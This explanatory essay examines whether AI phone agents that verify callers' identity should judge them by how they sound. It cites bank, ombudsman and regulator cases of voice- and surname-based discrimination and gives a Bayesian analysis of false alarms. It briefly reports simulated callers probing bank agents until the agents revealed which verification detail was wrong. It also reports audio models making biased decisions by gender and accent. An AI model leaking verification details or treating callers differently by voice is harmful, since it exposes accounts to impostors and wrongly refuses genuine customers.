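# Should AI agents that verify identity use expectations about how a customer sounds?

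## How an AI agent checks who is calling

Caller verification is how a bank, utility or other firm establishes that a person on the telephone holds the account they are asking about. Call-centre staff have done this for decades. AI agents, programs that hold a spoken conversation and can look up or change account records, now do it too. Banks use them for card services and clinics use them for patient intake, as Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues note in *VAmoS Bench* (2026).

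A genuine customer is a caller who holds the account, and an impostor is a caller who falsely claims to hold it. The agent has a few minutes on the phone to tell them apart, and the sound of the caller's voice may be part of its evidence. If the account belongs to a 68-year-old woman and the caller sounds like a young man, an agent may treat the call as suspicious. A firm that deploys such an agent has to decide whether to allow this. To decide, the firm needs to know when in the call the agent can make this inference and what other evidence the agent has by then.

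### One call, from greeting to account change

Suppose a caller tells a bank's AI agent that she is Teresa Nowak, has lost her card, and wants a new one sent to a new address. The account record lists Mrs Teresa Nowak, born in 1958.

Before the caller speaks, software compares the incoming number with the one on file and may examine the device and the network route. TechRadar's *AI voice fraud is exploiting contact centers*, an opinion piece by an executive at the identity-verification firm Daon, lists odd routing and unexpected delay among the possible signs of tampering. A matching number counts in the caller's favour, but the comparison isn't conclusive, since fraudsters can fake a number and honest people borrow phones.

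The caller gives a name next, which the agent uses to find the customer's record but which doesn't prove who is calling. The record also holds a title, a date of birth and a surname, which are enough to form a demographic expectation. This is a belief about how a customer should sound, based on recorded sex, title, age, name or origin rather than on the customer's own past recordings.

The agent then asks knowledge questions. Meyer and colleagues test an agent in simulated calls to a fictional bank. It asks for the last four digits of a card, then the caller's name and either the address or the phone number on file. It may not read anything back until the answers match. If they do not match, it must not share or change anything, and it must refer the caller to a published number. For a later test in *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) built a utility company's agent that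 asks for an account number, a full name and one further detail, such as a postal code or the amount of the last bill. Verification locks after three failures, but the agent can still transfer the caller to a person.

At the fictional bank, the language model looks up the record and judges whether the caller's answers match it. At the utility, separate code compares them and returns yes or no, and the agent cannot use any account tool until the result is yes. The sound of a caller's voice cannot change the code's result, but it can change a language model's judgment, because the model receives the answers, the record and in some designs the voice together, with only its instructions to keep them separate. Instructions are a weak safeguard, as the bank agents showed when simulated callers probed them to learn which detail they had got wrong. The agents were supposed to keep this secret, but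 they handled only 13 of 33 calls correctly.

Knowledge questions can reject real customers and accept impostors. *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026), from New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme, describes an older, long-standing customer who rang her bank about her statements. The bank's process had four questions and allowed one miss, and staff could not change the questions or use discretion. She missed two of the first three. One asked when she had opened a particular account, which the ombudsman thought few long-standing customers could answer. She said the call made her feel like a scammer. The ombudsman rejected her complaint but suggested that the bank review its questions. An impostor who has bought stolen personal data may be able to answer all four questions.

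A one-time code, sent to the phone or app on file, tests whether the caller has the customer's device. Firms tend to save it for riskier requests. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) includes simulated help-desk calls with three tiers of authentication, depending on how sensitive the request is: a standard check, a one-time code and a manager-level check. Similarly, Mrs Nowak might hear her balance after answering the knowledge questions but need a code before the bank posts a card to an address that isn't on file.

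Some firms add a voice check. *Telephony Voice Agent for Banking Services* (2026) proposes a passive check that compares the caller's pitch and tone with a stored voice ID during the conversation, and suggests that this would make explicit security questions unnecessary. That looks optimistic now that software can copy a voice. Voice recognition also does not suit everyone, and some people must prove their identity another way. The ombudsman accepted both points in *DRN-6253088*, a British Financial Ombudsman Service decision about a customer whom Halifax would not register for voice recognition.

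At the end, the agent can pass the caller, require an extra check (further proof of identity) before it carries out the request, hold the request for a member of staff to review, or refuse it.

### Three questions about a voice

"The voice doesn't match" can mean three different things, and a firm that doesn't distinguish them will have trouble writing a rule about any of them.

Speaker verification compares a caller's voice with an earlier recording of the same customer. Synthetic-voice detection judges whether a machine produced the speech, regardless of whose voice it imitates. An agent that uses demographic expectations judges only whether the caller sounds like the kind of person described in the customer's record, which requires neither an earlier recording nor signs of synthetic speech. A voice mismatch occurs when the caller seems not to sound like that kind of person. The dispute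 is only about demographic expectations, and a bank can forbid its agent to use them while keeping the other two checks.

Three callers to Mrs Nowak's account show how the results come apart.

| Caller | Speaker verification | Synthetic-voice detection | Demographic expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Nowak, who has a deep voice | Match: her earlier recording is just as deep | Human | Mismatch |
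| Mrs Nowak with a heavy cold | Weaker match, perhaps a failure | Human | Usually fits |
| An impostor using a clone of her voice | May well match | Machine, if the detector works | Fits |

A cold changes the customer's voice only temporarily, so she can call back next week or make a new recording. If her voice is naturally deeper than expected for a woman, the same mismatch will occur on every call, and she can't fix it without changing how she speaks. A clone of her voice fully matches the demographic expectation because it copies her age, sex and accent, among other features.

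These callers were chosen as cases where the checks give different results, so they don't show how often each case occurs. A man who stole Mrs Nowak's details and called in his own voice would correctly trigger a voice mismatch. Human staff have long used this cue. The TechRadar piece lists "does this sound like a 32-year-old woman from New York?" among their most basic tools, and adds that a voice bot defeats it because a bot can sound like anyone.

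Some tools can now clone a voice from a few seconds of recorded audio. Goldstein and Sattar (2026), in *The voice fraud threat to banking*, report that synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions grew roughly twentyfold in 2024. Both work for a fraud-detection company, so the growth figure deserves some caution. They also report that many detectors that do well in the laboratory lose accuracy on ordinary phone audio, which is noisy and compressed. Qasim, in *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission*, cites FBI figures for 2025 of 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses, though these cover all AI-driven scams, not just calls to banks.

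Banks have responded by relying less on the voice alone and more on the voice combined with behaviour and the transaction. McConvey (2026), in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations*, reports that the vendors Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop are adding continuous fraud detection while people talk. A caller who satisfied the agent at the start may therefore face an extra check ten minutes later, and there is more time for her voice to raise suspicion.

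### What reaches the model: words or sound

Whether an agent can detect a voice mismatch depends on its design. In a transcript-only agent, one component turns speech into text, a language model reads the text and decides what to do, and another component speaks the reply. The language model receives no audio, so it cannot tell from the sound that a caller is hoarse, elderly or Polish. A direct-audio agent passes the sound itself to the model, including the intonation, background noise and speaker characteristics that transcription discards. Both kinds are in use. Of the fourteen systems in the utility test, six took in speech directly and eight worked through a transcript.

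A firm may not be able to tell from the product label which kind of system it has bought. One of those six direct-audio systems uses a second language model to call tools, so anyone checking it has to find out what input each model receives.

An agent that receives only a transcript can't compare a caller's voice with the customer's record, but it can still treat callers differently because of their names. A name like "Teresa Nowak" suggests a sex and perhaps a national origin. The agent also sees the caller's phrasing and grammar, and the title and date of birth on the record. An agent that receives audio directly gets both the name and the voice, and can compare them.

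Accent can also do harm when nobody has any expectation about it, because agents may mishear the caller. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested three direct-audio systems on simulated customer-service tasks. Authentication was the main bottleneck in the failed calls they examined, as the agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out. Replacing American accents with a more varied set reduced completion of retail tasks by about ten percentage points on average, with a drop of eighteen points for xAI's system and one for Google's. The voices were synthetic, so these figures are only a rough guide to results with real callers.

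Transcript-only agents have the same weakness in their transcribers. In the utility test, 1,027 of 4,200 calls passed verification only because the name-matching code accepted some sound-alike spellings. The code still rejected "Kamila" for "Camila" because it requires the first letter to match. Such a refusal isn't based on a demographic expectation, though the customer would find it hard to tell the difference.

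### Where a demographic expectation can enter

The simplest way to make an agent use expectations about how a customer sounds is to write them into its prompt. For example, a line in the prompt might tell the agent to ask more questions when a caller does not sound like the customer on file. That line is easy to find and delete. A vaguer instruction, such as to watch for anything unusual about the caller, is harder to judge because what counts as unusual depends on the model.

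A risk score can conceal the same judgment. Separate software could estimate the caller's age and sex from the audio, compare them with the record, and combine the result with the device and phone number into a single score. The agent would receive the score and order an extra check. This could happen even if the agent works only from a transcript, and a reader of the transcript would see no sign of it.

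Models can also react to a voice when nobody has asked them to. For *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*, He, Qi and colleagues (2025) played GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, 20 male and 23 female synthetic voices, all saying "I consider myself a great construction worker". Asked whether the speaker should get a promotion, the model recommended it for 65% of the male voices and 34.8% of the female ones. For a job selling makeup, the figures were 45% and 26%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the sample was small and some variations of the set-up showed little or no bias. He and colleagues argue from the model's dependence on voice that a model should receive audio only where its task requires it.

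*The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 2,880 interactions across three models, six English accents and two gender presentations, using voice cloning to hold the words constant. Eastern European-accented speech drew less helpful answers, especially when the voice sounded female. The answers stayed polite, so a supervisor who reviewed Mrs Nowak's calls for rudeness would find nothing wrong. Neither experiment involved checking anyone's identity. They show that voice can sway a model's decisions without prompting, but not how often it sways this model's.

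Finally, an agent's expectations about how a customer sounds can affect the outcome through staff. The agent may pass the caller but leave staff a note such as "caller sounded much younger than customer". A human colleague may then block the card an hour later because of the note, even though the log shows a successful verification. If the note stays on the file, the next agent to open the account may treat it as fact.

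### Counting the errors

Any of these checks can refuse a genuine customer, like the New Zealand woman who could not say when her account was opened. This error is called a false rejection. A check can also accept an impostor, such as a thief who reads out Mrs Nowak's details from a stolen file and receives her new card, which is called a false acceptance.

Speaker verification and synthetic-voice detection both produce a score, and the firm chooses the threshold at which to act on it. A stricter threshold stops more impostors but also turns away more genuine customers. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false rejections and false acceptances are equally frequent. A speaker-verification system with an equal error rate of 4% has a threshold at which it rejects 4 of every 100 genuine customers and accepts 4 of every 100 impostors. A system with an equal error rate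 of 50% performs no better than chance. The equal error rate is useful for comparing systems, but a firm doesn't have to operate at that threshold, and an average can hide a much higher rate for some groups of customers.

A check that errs at the same rate in both directions can still refuse many more genuine customers than it passes impostors. The numbers depend on the base rate, which is the share of all calls that come from impostors. Goldstein and Sattar put the share of bank calls flagged as potentially fraudulent in 2024 at roughly one in 750, or 0.13%. A flag doesn't confirm that the caller is an impostor, so this is only a rough guide to the base rate. If it were the true rate, 75,000 calls would include 100 impostors, and a check that errs 4% of the time in each direction would pass 4 of them and refuse 2,996 genuine customers.

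A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a sign suggests that a caller is an impostor. It is the share of impostors who show the sign divided by the share of genuine customers who do. If 30% of impostors and 10% of genuine customers call from an unfamiliar number, the ratio for that sign is 3. A sign with a ratio of 1 is equally common in both groups, so it doesn't help tell them apart, however odd it may seem.

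## What happened when bank staff judged people by voice or surname

Bank staff compared callers' voices with account records long before AI agents answered calls, and some used similar rules of thumb about surnames. Little of this is documented, because customers often never learned the reason for a decision. In two cases, an outside body got the reason from the bank. A British ombudsman examined a Lloyds employee's decision to block a customer because of her voice, and a US regulator examined how Citibank treated applicants with Armenian surnames.

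### The Lloyds block

The Financial Ombudsman Service's 2024 decision *DRN-4648213* concerns a customer identified only as Miss A. In November 2022 she was in Jordan visiting her parents, who were very ill and whom she hadn't seen for seven years. She had told her bank, Lloyds, about the trip. On 23 November she tried five times within about an hour to send US dollars to her own Jordanian account, but couldn't complete the two-factor check because her phone wasn't roaming properly. She rang the bank, and an employee put through a payment of $11,284. Lloyds then cancelled it because the employee hadn't asked for a code required for every payment to Jordan.

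Miss A spent much of 28 November on the phone trying to fix this. Staff passed her from team to team, several calls dropped, and the bank twice flagged the payment for a security check. She passed one check in the morning. In the afternoon she reached an employee in the card fraud team, who called her "Sir" before opening her record and again afterwards. She passed security on this call too, but the employee then told her to take photo ID to a branch, and repeated the instruction when she asked how she could do that from abroad. After the call, Lloyds blocked her whole account.

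Miss A is transgender. Lloyds later confirmed that the only reason for the block was that the employee thought the pitch and tone of her voice did not fit the name and title on the account.

She bought a new ticket, flew home early and went to her branch on 5 December. The manager checked her ID and rang the fraud team, who lifted the block. Even then, staff asked her inappropriate questions about her transition and pressed her to have it recorded on her file.

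Lloyds at first denied any error, then offered £75. An investigator at the ombudsman service proposed £500. Lloyds refused, saying that it had a duty to protect accounts and had not known that she was transgender. The ombudsman, Fiona Mallinson, awarded £750 for distress and inconvenience, £327.20 for the flight and £148.91 for phone calls, and Lloyds agreed to pay. The £750 covered the missing code, the misdirected calls and the branch visit as well as the voice judgment.

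Mallinson accepted that staff must sometimes challenge a caller. She had no objection to the two flags on the payment, because Miss A had attempted it several times and that was a legitimate reason to check. But comparing a customer's voice with a range expected for their gender was, she wrote, "no basis on which to identify any such risks". She gave four reasons:

1. Pitch and tone vary widely within any gender, for reasons that include genetics, hormones, surgery and ageing.
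2. Gender identities are so varied that the comparison means almost nothing.
3. Even a perfect way of matching voices to recorded gender would probably do little against fraud, because people of all genders commit it and technology can alter a voice.
4. An employee's opinion of a voice is subjective and depends on that employee's own assumptions.

The first reason is hard to dispute and applies to software as much as to people. The third is weaker than it seems. The cue misses impostors of the customer's own sex and those with good voice-changing software, but it can still catch a man who rings about a woman's account in his own voice. The cue's value depends on how often each kind of impostor calls, and the decision contains no figures on this.

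The fourth reason may apply less to an AI agent, which could judge the same voice more consistently than different employees would. That consistency would not have helped Miss A, because an agent that consistently misjudged her voice would have blocked her on every call.

Mallinson upheld the complaint even though she found no malicious intent and no evidence that staff had intentionally treated Miss A differently because of her race or because she is transgender. On her reasoning, a firm whose AI agent did the same thing would owe the customer compensation even if nobody had meant any harm.

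### The same check at other banks

Customers in Britain and Canada had been describing this kind of treatment for years. This evidence is weaker than in the Lloyds case because it consists of press interviews with customers and short replies from banks. PinkNews covered a Santander customer in 2017 (*Trans woman's bank account blocked because she 'sounded like a man'*) and an HSBC customer in 2019 (*Trans woman in battle with bank*). Xtra Magazine interviewed two customers of TD, a Canadian bank, around 2014. VICE's *Bank Security Measures Are Making Life Difficult for Trans Customers*, from around 2017, includes a customer of BMO, another Canadian bank.

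| Customer and bank | What the customer reported | What the bank said |
|---|---|---|
| Drew Dalziel, Santander | Santander blocked her account for a week, though she had already given it her deed poll papers | Staff told her gender was part of the security checks; a spokesperson said staff had not followed the process for trans customers |
| Ellen Westerleigh, HSBC | She answered every security question correctly, but staff still sent her to a branch | It apologised and said it had recently changed its systems and training |
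| "Sam", TD | She answered the security questions, but staff refused to serve her by phone | It used "voice authentication", among other practices, to prevent fraud |
| Julien Johnson, BMO | An operator refused access because Johnson's voice was "too deep"; a later operator granted it | It had adjusted some authentication protocols |

TD used the phrase "voice authentication," which now usually means speaker verification, but the trans customers described employees who judged them by ear. One of them, Emily-Rose Kinsley, said the employee never asked her security questions. In 2011, a gay man in Vancouver also told Xtra that TD had refused him access because an employee mistook his voice for a woman's.

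When Sam went to her branch, staff told her about a note on her account. It recorded that a man had called pretending to be her and that the bank had locked the account. An employee had guessed this from the caller's voice, but any colleague who read the note would have taken it as a record of attempted fraud.

A BMO call-centre operator who spoke to VICE anonymously gave the fullest account of how the check was meant to work. She said it was standard procedure to compare a caller's voice with the gender on file, but a mismatch alone was not supposed to be enough to refuse service. Correct answers to further questions should have removed the suspicion. This rule is much milder than the one the Lloyds employee applied, and it would be the easiest for a bank to defend.

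Enok Ripley, an artist in Montreal, called a bank about a credit card for the first time since hormone therapy had deepened Ripley's voice. The employee asked the usual questions, then more specific ones about past jobs and addresses, and asked several times whether Ripley was really the customer. After a long hold, he told Ripley to take two pieces of ID to the home branch, which was thousands of kilometres away. Ripley left the account suspended for about a month. The BMO operator thought the employee had not followed protocol.

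VICE reported that staff had a reason to refuse any caller they doubted, even one the protocol would have let through. An operator can lose their job for letting an impostor into an account, but hardly ever for turning away a genuine customer. A firm could give an AI agent the same incentive by scoring it on the impostors it lets through but not on the customers it refuses.

The banks defended the check as protection for the customer, which is a reasonable concern, since an impostor who gets through can empty an account. TD told VICE that customers could "self-identify", and the bank would then note this on their accounts and stop using voice as a security measure for them. This helps customers who know about the option and are willing to use it, but it requires them to disclose something private to avoid a problem that the bank created. Kinsley said that TD had annotated her file without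 her consent, and Mallinson later held that no customer should have to disclose that they are transgender to get fair treatment. Gabrielle Bouchard, a trans advocate in Montreal, proposed to VICE that banks drop the check for everyone.

### Surnames at Citibank

A surname can raise suspicion before an applicant has spoken to anyone. The best-documented example is in the *Consent Order* (2023) of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US financial regulator. A consent order is a settlement that a company accepts without a trial.

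The order concerns store-branded credit cards that Citibank issued for retailers such as Home Depot and Best Buy. Employees reviewed some applications by hand. From at least 2015 through 2021, the CFPB found, these employees looked out for surnames ending in "-ian" or "-yan", which are common among Armenians. They were especially suspicious if the applicant lived in or near Glendale, a California city with a large Armenian community. They expected such applicants to "bust out", meaning to run up large charges and then leave the country or otherwise not pay. Some employees called them "Armenian bad guys".

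The CFPB listed these acts as harmful to applicants:

- denying the application, or approving it on worse terms
- applying extra scrutiny, such as asking for proof of income or assets
- placing a block or hold on the account
- referring the applicant to a fraud prevention unit, which might freeze the account, cut the credit limit or close it.

Most items on this list fall short of a refusal. The CFPB treated demanding more paperwork from applicants, or referring them to colleagues, as a harm in itself when it was done because of their perceived origin. This is directly relevant to AI agents, because a firm may assume that merely asking some callers for more proof does no harm.

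According to the CFPB, Citibank took corrective action against employees who failed to spot and deny these applications, and that action could affect their performance ratings, pay and authority to approve applications. The CFPB also said that supervisors and trainers told staff not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded lines.

US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, so staff had to put reasons in writing for these refusals. In 2016 one employee, having declined an applicant for "possible credit abuse/YAN", messaged a colleague to ask for "some reasons I can use", and the colleague supplied several. In 2018 another employee emailed a group manager and others to ask how to document such refusals, since staff could not tell customers that the reason was Glendale. An applicant who received a letter with a false reason might have spent months trying to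 fix a credit problem she didn't have.

The CFPB also ran regressions on the applications that staff had reviewed by hand, to compare applicants who were similar in other respects. Citibank denied applicants with these surnames more often, and the difference was too large to be likely by chance. The order does not give the size of the difference.

Citibank agreed to pay $1.4 million to affected applicants and a $24.5 million penalty. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to Banking Dive, the bank said a few employees had bypassed its fraud procedures while trying to stop "a well-documented Armenian fraud ring" in parts of California. It apologised and said basing credit decisions on national origin was unacceptable.

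The ring may well have existed. If it did, Citibank would know that some fraudsters had Armenian surnames, but staff needed to know what share of applicants with Armenian surnames were fraudsters. About 250,000 Armenian Americans live in Los Angeles County, according to Darmiento's *Trump administration terminates Citibank consent order prohibiting Armenian American discrimination*, and even a large ring would be a tiny fraction of them. Rohit Chopra, the CFPB's director at the time, said in *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra on Press Call* that some of the rejected applicants fully met the criteria for approval, and that the need to limit fraud was no excuse for breaking the law. Under the settlement, Citibank had to exclude from compensation anyone with a documented case of fraud against them.

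### The argument over the settlement

The consent order was due to run until November 2028, with yearly statistical checks for discrimination. The CFPB, under new leadership, ended it three years early. In the CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (October 2025), acting director Russell Vought justified this by saying that Citibank had paid the penalty, compensated applicants and taken steps to prevent further violations. He also waived any alleged failure to comply. The document restates the violations found in 2023 and does not withdraw them.

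In the *Letter to CFPB on Citi Discrimination* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), eight members of Congress called the termination an abdication of the bureau's duty to protect consumers. Vought had credited Citibank only with meeting "certain obligations", so they asked which ones it had not met. They also asked what Citibank had changed in its fraud prevention and in any algorithmic screening of names.

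Vought replied in May 2026, in a letter seen by Banking Dive, that Citibank had no unfulfilled obligations and had committed to keep monitoring. He called the original case "outrageous overreach" and said the penalty was 17 times the compensation. He attributed the conduct to "a few underwriters at one location", whom Citibank dismissed after learning of the matter from the CFPB in July 2020. He also said that too few applications were affected for any statistical analysis to detect the effect.

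The last claim contradicts the 2023 order, unless Vought meant an analysis of all Citibank's applications and not just those that staff reviewed by hand. His mention of a "few underwriters" is also hard to reconcile with the findings about trainers and supervisors. But Citibank settled, so no court has tested those findings. A court may still do so, since Darmiento reports that hundreds of customers have sued. Some of them say Citibank closed accounts they had held for years.

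Vought also wrote in his letter that more than 100 of the 573 people who were sent compensation were not Armenian. They included people with the surnames "Christian" and "Bryan", which end in "-ian" and "-yan" as many Armenian surnames do. If his count is right, more than one in six people on the list were not Armenian.

He offered this as evidence that the compensation was misdirected, and it may have been, if Citibank's staff could tell a Bryan from a Petrosyan and didn't discriminate against the Bryans. But it also shows how poorly a surname ending identifies origin. The rule picks up people who aren't Armenian and misses Armenians who have taken a spouse's name or shortened their own. A bank that used it to find members of a fraud ring would be guessing that the ending means a customer is Armenian, which is quite often wrong, and then that being Armenian means the customer is committing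 fraud.

Some people on the list had never suspected anything. Garrett Boorojian, a stay-at-home father in Florida, at first thought the $2,600 cheque he received from Citibank was a mistake or a scam, according to American Banker's *'Not a political issue'*.

### Names and nationality in Dutch screening

Citibank's employees picked out Armenian names on purpose. A Dutch case about the bank ING shows that software can produce a similar result without anyone choosing a group. The case concerns screening for sanctions, not fraud, but an AI agent might use a similar method of stopping a payment because of a name and then questioning the customer.

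European sanctions lists contain thousands of names, and Dutch banks must not pay anyone on them. ING's software searched payments for names that fully or partly matched a listed one, allowing for typing errors. An employee then decided whether to block the payment and question the customer. One man transferred €100 to his ING account from another of his accounts and put his brother's Arabic-sounding surname in the description. ING blocked the payment and asked for the brother's full name, address and date of birth. When the man rang to ask why, ING would not explain. The same thing happened when he later made another transfer. ING also repeatedly blocked payments by a woman who had mentioned her husband, and asked her for the same details more than once, which it admitted was wrong.

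*ING discriminates against two customers by blocking and verifying payments* (2024) explains why the Human Rights Board, the Dutch human rights institute, found against the bank. The software stopped customers of non-Dutch origin more often because most names on the sanctions lists sound foreign to Dutch ears, though ING did not select foreign names as such. ING argued that regulators would punish it severely for letting through a single forbidden payment, and that investigating every match separately before troubling the customer would be unworkable. The board accepted the purpose of the screening but found the harm to these customers disproportionate. It gave considerable weight to the bank's refusal to explain itself.

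The board's rulings are not binding. ING said it would explain its questions better. A year later, it apologised to customers for the way it had asked those questions, according to Dutch News' *ING apologises for discriminatory impact of anti-fraud checks* (2025).

The Dutch tax authority used nationality itself as one of the risk factors in software that checked applications for childcare benefit for errors and fraud, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* describes. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports figures showing that in 2018 the odds of the algorithm selecting a person of foreign descent for investigation were 5.7 times the odds for other people. That ratio doesn't isolate the effect of nationality, because the groups may have differed in other ways that the software took into account. The Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75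 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). It also found that the tax authority should have deleted the data on dual nationality, as IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* notes.

### No count of fraud caught, and no way to answer

Each of these suspicions had a plausible basis. Most women have higher voices than most men, Citibank said it faced a real fraud ring, and sanctions lists contain many Arabic names. But none of the cases includes a count of how much fraud the suspicion caught. Lloyds gave the ombudsman no such figure, and Citibank's public defence mentioned the fraud ring without giving a rate of fraud.

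ING could not show how many payments it had rightly stopped, according to *Sanctiecontroles* (van Praag, 2024), a commentary by a Dutch law professor. The board still accepted that the screening worked in general, which van Praag found strange. He also doubted that anyone evading sanctions would type a listed name into a payment description. He mostly blamed the Dutch government, for demanding that banks take almost no risk while criticising them for the discrimination that follows.

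The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Anti-money laundering checks* (2026) reaches a firmer conclusion about a related system. Dutch banks reported more than 530,000 unusual transactions in 2024, over twice as many as in 2020. Of the reports the auditors examined, 61.8% concerned people with foreign-sounding surnames, far more than their share of the population. The auditors could not explain this and did not assume discrimination. Migrant workers, for example, may more often be victims of exploitation that shows up in their accounts. The auditors accepted that treating groups differently might be justifiable if the checks demonstrably worked, but concluded that nobody could call the difference justified because nobody had measured whether they did. Likewise, a firm that wants its AI agent to use voice mismatches cannot call any resulting difference in treatment justified until it has measured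 whether those checks work.

The customers could not fix the problem themselves. Citibank gave its applicants false reasons, and ING gave its customers none. Knowing the true reason would have helped them complain, but it might not have got them their money. Santander told Dalziel that she sounded like a man, and she still had to borrow from her family because the bank wanted photo ID and hers was being replaced. A customer who gets a security answer wrong can look up the right one, but Miss A had already answered correctly and could not change how she sounded.

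## How much a voice mismatch says about fraud

Even without a published count of the impostors that voice mismatches catch, a firm can estimate the number from the base rate and the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule combines the two, and in its odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

The odds of fraud are the number of impostors for each genuine customer. If 1 call in 1,000 comes from an impostor, the odds are 1 to 999. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds tenfold, to 10 to 999. The chance that the caller is an impostor is then about 1%, so the caller is still almost certainly the customer.

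### A million calls

Suppose a bank's agent flags every caller whose voice doesn't seem to match the sex on record. The bank takes a million calls, 1,000 of them from impostors. Half of the impostors differ in sex from the customer they claim to be. The agent's software for judging sex from voice is wrong 2.7% of the time.

The agent flags about 486 of the 500 impostors whose sex differs from the customer's. It also flags about 14 of the 500 whose sex matches, because it misjudges their sex, so in total it flags about 500 of the 1,000 impostors and misses the other 500. Among the 999,000 calls from genuine customers, it wrongly flags 2.7%, or about 26,970, so about 1.8% of all its flags are correct.

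Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The mismatch occurs with 50% of impostors and 2.7% of genuine customers, so its likelihood ratio is about 18.5. Multiplying the prior odds of fraud, 1 to 999, by 18.5 gives roughly 1 to 54, or a probability of 1.8%.

A ratio of 18.5 is high for a single sign, but impostors are so rare among the callers that most flags would still be wrong. For half of the flags to be right, the software could misjudge only about 1 genuine customer in 2,000.

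A voice that fits the record is weak evidence against fraud. Half of impostors and 97.3% of genuine customers have a voice that fits, so a fitting voice only lowers the chance of fraud from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,945. It would be a mistake for an agent to relax its other checks because the person calling as Mrs Nowak sounded like a woman in her sixties.

### Which inputs anyone has measured

The best data is on the base rate of fraud, though it comes from companies that sell fraud detection. Pindrop's *Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025) gives a rate of 1 in 599 calls across its customers in 2024, with 1 in 650 at banks and 1 in 1,145 at credit unions. VoxEQ, which sells software that estimates age and sex from a voice, gives a lower rate of about 1 in 1,500 in a press release carried by IT Digest. That rate is based on 29,000 known fraud calls among a projected 44 million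 a day at the 15 largest US banks.

These figures count fraudulent calls, and not every fraudulent caller is an impostor. In Pindrop's data, 39% of fraud calls were attempts to take over an account, and 45% were phishing, which includes calls to collect or confirm a customer's details. About 10% came from real account holders who were lying for gain, and whose voices would fit the record. If fraud at banks divides in the same way, about 1 in 1,660 bank calls is a takeover attempt, and about 1 in 770 is either a takeover attempt or phishing. The example's rate of 1 in 1,000 lies between the two.

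The rate may have risen since. Pindrop's *The Year Trust Broke* (2026) reports that AI fraud grew by 1,210% during 2025 and other fraud by 195%, but it gives no new rate per call.

The share of impostors whose sex differs from the customer's is an assumption, because there seems to be no public measurement of it for telephone fraud. The nearest substitute combines two sets of US figures. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Aggravated Identity Theft* reports that 77% of the people convicted of that federal offence in fiscal year 2025 were men. Harrell and Thompson (2023), in *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021*, estimate from a national survey that 54% of victims were women. If thieves chose victims regardless of sex, about 52% of pairs of thief and victim would be of opposite sexes.

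That weakly supports the example's 50%. Convicted offenders may differ from impostors who phone banks, and an impostor with a long list of stolen records can pick customers of their own sex. Victims can't tell us much about the impostors either, since only 5% of those in the survey knew anything about who had done it.

The 2.7% error rate comes from *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model on clips of celebrity interviews, not telephone calls. When the model named the speaker's sex, it was right 97.3% of the time. A purpose-built classifier might do better, and a poor phone line might make either one less accurate. The error rate could also be higher than average for some groups.

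The bank also has to know each customer's recorded sex. If it guesses this from first names and is wrong for 1% of customers, false alarms rise from 2.7% to about 3.6% of genuine calls, even though the software classifies voices as accurately as before.

### Changing the inputs

Each row below changes one input and keeps the rest of the example the same. The last two rows assume that every genuine customer passes the one-time code.

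| Change | Impostors flagged | Genuine customers flagged | Flags that are right | False alarms per impostor caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 26,973 | 1.8% | 54 |
| Impostors make 1 call in 1,660 | 301 | 26,984 | 1.1% | 90 |
| Impostors make 1 call in 217, three times Pindrop's 2024 fraud rate for banks | 2,308 | 26,875 | 7.9% | 12 |
| Software is wrong 1% of the time | 500 | 9,990 | 4.8% | 20 |
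| Only a tenth of impostors are of the other sex | 122 | 26,973 | 0.45% | 222 |
| A one-time code has already stopped 78% of impostors | 110 | 26,973 | 0.41% | 245 |
| A one-time code has already stopped 95% of impostors | 25 | 26,973 | 0.09% | 1,079 |

Even the most favourable row has 12 false alarms for each impostor caught, so a mismatch can't be treated as proof of fraud. The Lloyds employee who blocked Miss A's account acted on a sign that, on these figures, is wrong more than nine times out of ten. The cue may still be worth using, because a false alarm might delay a customer by thirty seconds, while a missed impostor might take her savings.

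### What the cue adds to the other checks

An agent has usually asked for other evidence before it acts on a voice, so the mismatch is useful only if it catches impostors the other checks missed. If a code has stopped 95% of impostors, only 50 of the original 1,000 remain, and the mismatch catches 25 of them. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because genuine customers pass the code and still have their voices judged.

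Banks should not count on one-time codes to stop 95% of impostors. Among 8,618 confirmed fraud calls at one large financial organisation, Pindrop found that more than 1,300 impostors passed a one-time code, and it reports a success rate of 22%. (That is presumably 22% of those who faced a code, since 1,300 is only 15% of all the calls.) Knowledge questions did worse. In 2,490 fraud calls to ten financial institutions, impostors passed them 53% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 9% at one institution to 90% at another.

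A bank with poor security questions and no code therefore gets more from a voice mismatch than a bank with good questions and a code, but it would also get more from better questions or a code. How much credit the mismatch deserves for the 500 impostors depends on how many of them a better check would have stopped.

All of this assumes independence, meaning that impostors who beat the code are as likely to sound wrong as those who don't, which may not be true. A professional who can trick a customer into reading out a code may also own voice-changing software, and in that case the mismatch catches fewer than 25 of the remaining 50. But a grandson who reads the code off his grandmother's phone sounds nothing like her. A bank could learn which type is more common only by measuring the likelihood ratio among calls that have already passed its other checks.

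A voice mismatch is most useful on a call that is already suspicious. Suppose the device, the call's route and an odd request have raised the chance of fraud to 5%. A mismatch with a likelihood ratio of 18.5 would then raise it to 49%. This assumes the ratio holds for suspicious calls in particular, and nobody has published a figure for those either.

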